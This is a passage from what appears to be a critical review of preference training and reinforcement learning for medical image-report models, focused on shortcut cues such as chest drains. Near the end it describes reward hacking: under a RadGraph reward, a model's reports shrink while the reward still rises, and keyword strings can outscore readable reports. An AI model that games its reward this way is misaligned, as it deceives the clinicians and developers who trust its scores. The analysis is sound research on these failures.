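Clinical scores were higher with this second image than with ordinary DPO on the same rewritten reports. A simple report generator's average F1 over 14 findings was 0.389 after SFT, 0.420 after DPO and 0.437 with DPO-Clin's image pairs. Some of the gain could come from the extra training signal, because each example has two losses on two images. As evidence of grounding, the researchers show attention maps for selected cases, in which DPO-Clin's attention matches the lesions better. They did not remove a known cue from an image and count how many answers changed, although their retrieval method could conveniently supply the test images.

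Other methods rely more on the text. *CheXPO* (2025) selects training examples for a chest radiograph model by the model's confidence and the similarity between cases. It also constructs counterfactual rationales, altered explanations that serve as the contrast in the preference pairs. The loss is standard DPO, with the same image for both answers. A rationale could draw the model's attention to the right evidence, such as the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. But in the training data, a description of that line would accompany drains as often as the diagnosis does, so the model could learn to write it whenever a drain is visible, which would make the same shortcut more convincing.

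In *Beyond Surface Features*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to suppress shortcuts. Their method, DEPO, perturbs the evidence in both the text and the image to discourage reliance on cues unrelated to the cause. It also replaces the rejected answers as training proceeds, since the model learns little from a pair based on an error it no longer makes. They report consistent improvements on medical questions and report generation. Such scores are evidence against a shortcut only if the benchmark contains enough cases in which the shortcut fails. In the invented hospital, for example, a model that stopped using the drain could lose accuracy.

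### Randomly chosen rejected reports

All these methods require effort to find or write a suitable rejected answer. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025) instead drew the rejected report at random from other patients in the same training batch. They used the patient's own reference report as the preferred answer, with no human judgement or metric to rank the two.

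They tested five existing versions of report generators. RadCliQ, a composite score designed to match radiologists' preferences, improved in all ten comparisons on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. In one of the larger gains, the inverted score (higher is better) rose from 0.626 to 0.673. On IU X-Ray, which they used only for testing, the inverted score rose for two versions and fell for three. One radiologist reviewed 100 MIMIC-CXR cases and preferred the new report in 33, the original in 7 and neither in the other 60.

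Better clinical scores after DPO do not show that a model has learned clinical preferences. Most random reports differ from the correct one in many ways, so contrasting them mainly teaches the model to match reports to images. Any visible feature mentioned in reports can help with this matching, including the patient's position, a pacemaker or a tube. The study also has no control with further SFT on the same reports. In the nine-version benchmark, further SFT alone produced much of the gain on questions.

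Random selection has an advantage over the usual pairs. Both reports come from the same collection, so the pairs have no average bias in length or style. However, the link between an image cue and a diagnosis remains. The table applies three ways of building pairs to the invented hospital, where 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax. It includes only pairs in which exactly one answer asserts a pneumothorax.

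| Pairs | Drain visible: preferred answer asserts pneumothorax | No drain: preferred answer asserts pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against wrong answer, every patient | 80 of 98 | 20 of 902 |
| Own report against a random patient's | about 72 of 74 | about 18 of 106 |
| Correct against wrong answer, only patients the drain rule gets wrong | 0 of 18 | 20 of 20 |

In the second row, each random report has a 10% chance of describing a pneumothorax. This leaves 90% of the pairs from patients who have one and 10% of the pairs from patients who do not. In both rows, the odds that the preferred answer asserts a pneumothorax are 196 times as high with a drain as without.

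The relationship is reversed in the third row, where developers build pairs only from the errors of a model that follows the drain rule. Every pair then contradicts the rule, so DPO should weaken it or even teach the opposite. DPO-Clin's main term works on errors like this, while FIRE-MPO also makes pairs from answers that were already correct. Two DPO studies could therefore use the same radiographs and accurate labels but change reliance on the drain in opposite directions. Real models also make other errors, and mistakes in the reference labels would weaken the effect.

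One published example also shows that a report can become more detailed without becoming more reliable. The radiologist had written that the tip of a feeding tube lay over the middle of the stomach. The original model's report compared the image with an earlier one. After random DPO, the model's report no longer did this, but it placed the tip of the tube outside the image and described the effusion on the right as both large and small to moderate. Samokhin and colleagues present the example as an improvement in clinical detail.

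### Preferences for outlines

Preference training also works for segmentation models, which outline organs or lesions. In *Enhancing SAM with Efficient Prompting and Preference Optimization for Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, Konwer, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated annotator to rate candidate outlines and trained a model on the ratings with DPO. They measured the accuracy of the outlines on radiographs, ultrasound and CT, which does not show whether the model relied on a known cue.

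An accurate outline is stronger evidence than a correct word, because the model has to find the right place in the image. But the outline can still depend on a shortcut. For example, a model might find a pneumothorax by searching near the tip of a drain. It would then produce good outlines for treated patients, who have drains, and none for untreated ones. Researchers could test this by removing the drain from the image and measuring how far the outline moves, both before and after preference training.

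## Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, before and after

Researchers have counted how many answers change when the image changes, both before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule marks each answer right or wrong. None of the studies in the previous section made the same count before and after preference training.

RLVR is relevant to preference optimisation because both reward a model for its final answer, regardless of which cue the model used. But RLVR uses no preferences, so its effects may not carry over to DPO. GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, also trains without reference answers, so the model can't copy their style the way models trained with DPO did.

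### Accuracy and image sensitivity after RLVR

In March 2026, Zafar and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original general model, whose results appear in an earlier section, and two versions that the MedVLThinker project had trained with RLVR. One was trained on 23,000 medical questions without images, the other on questions with images from PMC-VQA. MedVLThinker reported that text-only training improved benchmark accuracy by about 1.38%, against 0.16% for image-text training, and attributed the difference to data quality. Zafar and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks rewarded text shortcuts.

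Each model answered the same 400 questions, 100 from each of four collections, with each of three images: the right one, a plain grey one and a wrong one from the same collection. Visual reliance is again the accuracy lost with the wrong image, and image sensitivity is the share of answers that change.

| | Original model | Text-only RLVR | Image-text RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right image | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
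| Accuracy, grey image | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy, wrong image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual reliance | 12.7 points | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |

Image-text RLVR raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the right image and by 5.0 points with the wrong one, while the share of answers that changed when the image changed fell by 8.4 points. A model that had learned to rely more on the text would show this pattern.

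The samples are small, though. Zafar and colleagues give confidence intervals only for visual reliance on PathVQA, and all three include zero. After text-only RLVR, for example, the model answered 65% of those questions correctly with the wrong slide and 56% with the right one, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −21 to +5 points. For all 400 questions, a rough calculation that treats the models' answers as independent samples gives a margin of error of about seven points either way for a change in accuracy or image sensitivity. The fall in image sensitivity is slightly larger than that margin, and the rise in accuracy is well within it.

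The clearest sign of a text shortcut comes from PMC-VQA, which supplied the image-text training data. Accuracy there rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, from 29% to 48% with a grey one and from 25% to 44% with a wrong one. The model had evidently learned regularities in how these questions and options are written. It still used the image, since its accuracy after training was 13 points higher with the right image than with a wrong one.

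The VQA-RAD results are harder to interpret. Image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, which Zafar and colleagues describe as a collapse, but visual reliance rose from 9 to 17 points. If every question has two possible answers, the right image helped on 26% of questions and harmed on 17% before training, compared with 23% and 6% afterwards. Most of the drop in sensitivity was therefore an improvement, because it came from cases in which the right image had led the model to a wrong answer.

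The text-only model had the same starting point and training algorithm, but its image sensitivity hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers with GRPO therefore doesn't always make a model less sensitive to images, and something about the PMC-VQA questions probably contributed to the drop in the other model. The comparison can't identify what, because the two training sets differ in content and format as well as in whether they include images.

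Zafar and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for visual claims, meaning descriptions such as "irregular" or "upper left" that did not come from the question. Such claims appeared in 68% of responses from the original model and 70% after image-text RLVR. Among these responses, the share whose final answer stayed the same with a wrong image rose from 54.5% to 60.9%.

They call these cases hallucinated visual reasoning, but "yes" can be the correct answer for both images, and the model may have described each one accurately. After image-text RLVR, 60.2% of all answers stayed the same, almost exactly the share among responses with visual claims. The presence of a visual description therefore did not indicate whether the answer depended on the image.

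In one published example, the researchers replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. After image-text RLVR, the model replied that the question could not be answered from this type of image. After text-only RLVR, it mentioned the same problem but still described the liver as normal.

### The same models without an image

A July follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), tested the same three models without an image. Accuracy was 34.5% for the original model, 47.0% after text-only RLVR and 54.8% after image-text RLVR. The image-text model was only four points more accurate when given the right image.

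The July paper is not an independent replication of the March paper. The two share three authors and three model checkpoints, and their accuracies with the correct image, a grey image and a "shuffled" image match to within rounding. But the March paper describes a "shuffled" image as a different image from the same collection, while the July paper describes it as the same image cut into patches and rearranged. Such different changes would be unlikely to produce the same accuracies for all three models, so the figures probably come from the same runs and one of the descriptions is probably wrong. If the July description is correct, image sensitivity measures something weaker than it seemed to in March, because scrambled patches may still show the disease.

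The results without an image should also be treated with some caution. Zafar and colleagues report the share of questions that each model answered correctly with the image but wrongly without it. For every model, this share equals the difference between its accuracies with and without the image, which is possible only if no model ever answered a question correctly without the image and wrongly with it. That is implausible, because models answered 6.0% to 16.5% of questions correctly with a shuffled image but wrongly with the original one. The researchers may have calculated the share by subtracting one accuracy from the other, in which case the accuracies could still be right.

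Another possibility is that the original model sometimes declined to answer. It scored 43.5% with a grey image and 34.5% with no image. If the questions in three of the collections have two possible answers and those in PMC-VQA have four, random guessing would score about 44%. A model that declined about a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest would score 34.5%. Declining counts as an error and earns no reward under RLVR, so training would teach the model to guess instead. Neither paper reports how often the models declined, so this explanation is untested.

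Refusals cannot explain the whole result, because 54.8% is well above guessing. However, image-text RLVR raised accuracy by 20.3 points when the model received no image, but by only 2.8 points when it received the same text with a grey image. The estimated size of the text shortcut therefore depends heavily on what replaces the image. The grey image may have misled the model, for instance by making it report that nothing was abnormal.

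Neither RLVR model was significantly better than the original on the July paper's main measures. Accuracy rose 2.3 points after image-text RLVR, but the 95% confidence interval for that rise includes zero. The rise in accuracy without an image is probably too large to be due to chance, but possible refusals also affect this result the most.

### Rewarding answers that change with the image

The July paper also proposes a remedy called CORAL, which changes the reward. During training, the model answers each question twice, once with the right image v and once with a similar image v⁻ that has a different recorded answer. In the notation of the first section, with a* as the correct answer, the reward is

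$$r = \mathbf{1}\big[a_\pi(v,q)=a^*\big] + 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[a_\pi(v,q)\neq a_\pi(v^-,q)\big]$$

Suppose v shows a pneumothorax and a drain, and v⁻ shows a drain but no pneumothorax. A model that relies on the drain answers "yes" for both images and receives a reward of 1, while one that relies on the lung changes its answer and receives 1.5. DPO-Clin uses a similar contrast between two real images, but applies it through preferences.

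The bonus has two weaknesses. A model earns 0.5 even if its answer with the right image is wrong, as long as the answer changes with the similar image. The search for v⁻ also compares recorded answers that may belong to different questions. For example, the right image may have the answer "yes" to a question about pneumothorax, while the similar image has the answer "no" to one about an enlarged heart. If both images show a pneumothorax, the bonus encourages the model to change a correct answer. The similarity between paired images averaged 0.967 and reached the maximum of 1.00, so some pairs may be practically identical.

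CORAL's accuracy with the right image was 63.3%, which was 6.7 points above the original model (confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5 points). But it also gave the same answer with the right and shuffled images 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. This was the highest rate of any model in the comparison, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is unfavourable.

The published figures make it possible to divide the changed answers by whether the right image helped.

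| | Right image helped | Right image harmed | Wrong with both images | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.8% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 48.2% |
| Text-only RLVR | 27.0% | 16.5% | 6.5% | 50.0% |
| Image-text RLVR | 23.2% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 39.8% |
| CORAL | 22.5% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 30.2% |

Both image-text RLVR and CORAL reduced the number of changed answers. Image-text RLVR reduced helpful changes by 3.6 points and harmful ones by only 0.7 points. About half of the total decline in changed answers came from questions that the model got wrong with either image, where a change doesn't affect accuracy. CORAL reduced helpful changes by 4.3 points and harmful ones by 8.0 points, so the right image helped more often when it changed the answer. CORAL's visual reliance rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, although the confidence interval for that change includes zero.

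CORAL's reward may not apply to shuffled images. It encourages the model to distinguish between similar, intact images, and a model could do this well but still give a default answer to a shuffled one. The comparison of the four models omits their accuracy on the similar images, which would be a direct test of what CORAL learned.

It is also unclear how much the bonus contributed, because the researchers did not train a copy on the same examples without it. The training pairs came from three of the four test collections: PMC-VQA, PathVQA and SLAKE. Accuracy rose most on PMC-VQA, by 15 points, but the share of harmful changes there stayed about the same. The fourth collection, VQA-RAD, is a better test because it supplied no training pairs. Accuracy there rose by 6 points (interval −6 to +18), and harmful changes fell by 14 points (interval −21 to −8).

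In a separate test with 500 questions per benchmark, Zafar and colleagues replaced the original images with similar ones that had different recorded answers. They tested the original model, a smaller version and the two RLVR models. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones, which suggests that the models use medical images much less than everyday ones. But if some of the similar medical images have the same correct answer as the original, a model that relies on the image would also lose little accuracy.

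### Rewards for locations and reports

A reward can also depend on where the model locates a finding. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained RadVLM, a chest radiograph model, to draw boxes around organs, abnormalities and findings described in a phrase. They first used SFT on more than a million image-text pairs, then GRPO. The reward measured how closely the model's boxes matched the reference boxes, with partial credit for partial overlap. They also applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-VL, the general model they had built RadVLM from.

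The table gives mean average precision, scored out of 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The two phrase columns are for different collections.

| | Organs | Abnormalities | Phrases, MS-CXR | Phrases, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL after GRPO | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
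| RadVLM after SFT | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM after SFT and GRPO | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |

GRPO with this reward improved localisation in every comparison, so reinforcement learning on images does not necessarily weaken a model's use of the images. The organ scores are weaker evidence than the others, because a model can learn roughly where the heart usually lies without examining a particular image. Abnormalities vary more in position, but a model could still use a drain to locate a pneumothorax, as with the outlines in the previous section.

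The researchers trained separate versions for boxes and reports, so the better boxes do not show that the reports rely on the regions inside them. For reports, the reward was RadCliQ, the score that random DPO had improved. Training raised RadVLM's F1, pooled across all findings, from 49.0 to 57.0. GREEN, which was not part of the reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7. As with CheXalign, better scores do not show whether the model inferred a disease from that disease's own signs.

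The reports from Qwen3-VL suggest how a model can earn such a reward without becoming much better at diagnosis. After GRPO, its pooled F1 rose from 35.3 to 47.4, but its average F1 across 14 findings, which gives rare ones equal weight, rose only from 20.4 to 22.3. The gains must therefore have been mainly in common findings. Some of the improvement may have come from learning which findings radiologists mention most often.

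Gundersen and colleagues also tested other rewards for RadVLM, including RadGraph F1, which extracts clinical terms and their relations from two reports and measures how many match. With this reward, the average report shrank from 207 to 93 characters, and the pooled F1 for findings fell from 49.0 to 34.1. The RadGraph score rose only from 19.0 to 20.1, compared with 25.8 when the researchers used RadCliQ as the reward. They regard the short reports as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. DPO on pairs chosen by GREEN had instead made CheXagent's reports much longer.

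*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) shows another weakness of RadGraph F1, which can score nonsense above a readable report. A readable version of a report on a normal radiograph scored 0.500, while a string of repeated keywords such as "lungs", "clear", "effusion" and "normal" scored 0.750. The paper does not report that a trained model produced such a string. When Guo and colleagues used RadGraph F1 as a reward, their model's other scores seem to have improved slightly, unlike RadVLM's. The metric's weakness therefore does not always ruin training, and the difference between the two results may depend on the starting model or the version of the metric.

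For their main experiments, Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4 as the reward, which scores a generated report on the runs of up to four words it shares with the radiologist's report. They tried rewarding correct findings, which would seem more suitable, but that reward varied so much between sampled reports that training repeatedly broke down. With BLEU-4, the F1 for findings rose from 0.474 after SFT to 0.506 after reinforcement learning.

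To check whether BLEU-4 was a clinically useful reward, the researchers sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and the F1 for findings placed a report on the same side of its group's average in 75.6% of cases. For the other reports, the reward did not match clinical accuracy. A model can also earn BLEU-4 through a text shortcut, by learning the sentences that radiologists usually write.

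REVA-PO's prompt also includes a list of candidate findings for the report, which are the positive predictions of a separate image classifier that covers up to 14 findings. Leaving out the training stage that introduced this list lowered the final F1 from 0.506 to 0.446. The list can help the model detect real disease, but it also lets the model repeat a finding without using the image. If the classifier had inferred a pneumothorax from a drain, the shortcut would enter the report through the list. Swapping the image while keeping the list would show how often the model relies on the list alone.

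### Locations lost after supervised fine-tuning

Training can weaken the link between a model's answers and the visible evidence even without reinforcement learning. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 7,765 questions and answers from SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%. But when asked to locate organs in 418 test cases, the fine-tuned model produced no usable bounding boxes and replied with phrases such as "Left Lung" instead. A second run with a different random seed gave the same result.

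They then added box questions to the same training data in two ways. The overlap score in the table is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over usable boxes.

| Training | Usable boxes | Average overlap | Accuracy, closed SLAKE questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 of 418 | – | 77.1% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 418 of 418 | 0.021 | 79.7% |
| Answers and correct boxes | Restored | 0.390 | 78.4% |

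The original model's average overlap was 0.111. Training on shuffled boxes taught the model to write coordinates again, but not to place them correctly. Training on correct boxes, which made up about 15% of the examples, restored both abilities. Nearly half of the images in the location test had also appeared in training, but the overlap on the others was still 0.360.

The answer-only model could no longer show evidence by drawing boxes, perhaps because none of its training answers contained coordinates, but it may still have used the image. Accuracy was similar with and without the ability to locate organs, so a correct box beside an answer does not prove that the model used that region to reach it.

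Chen and colleagues also tested four general models, including GPT-5.5, on 589 SLAKE questions about anatomy. Cropping each image to the correct organ box lowered every model's accuracy on closed questions, by 0.9 to 18.0 points, even though cropping should help if the answer lies inside the box. The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of surrounding anatomy, but cropping may also remove shortcuts or make the image look unfamiliar.

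The answer-only experiment does not show whether RLVR caused the drop in image sensitivity in the March study, because SFT on the same PMC-VQA questions might have caused a similar drop. MedVLThinker's developers tried SFT on PMC-VQA, and according to Zafar and colleagues it reduced accuracy by as much as 9.67%. Testing that model with swapped images would show whether SFT also reduced its image sensitivity.
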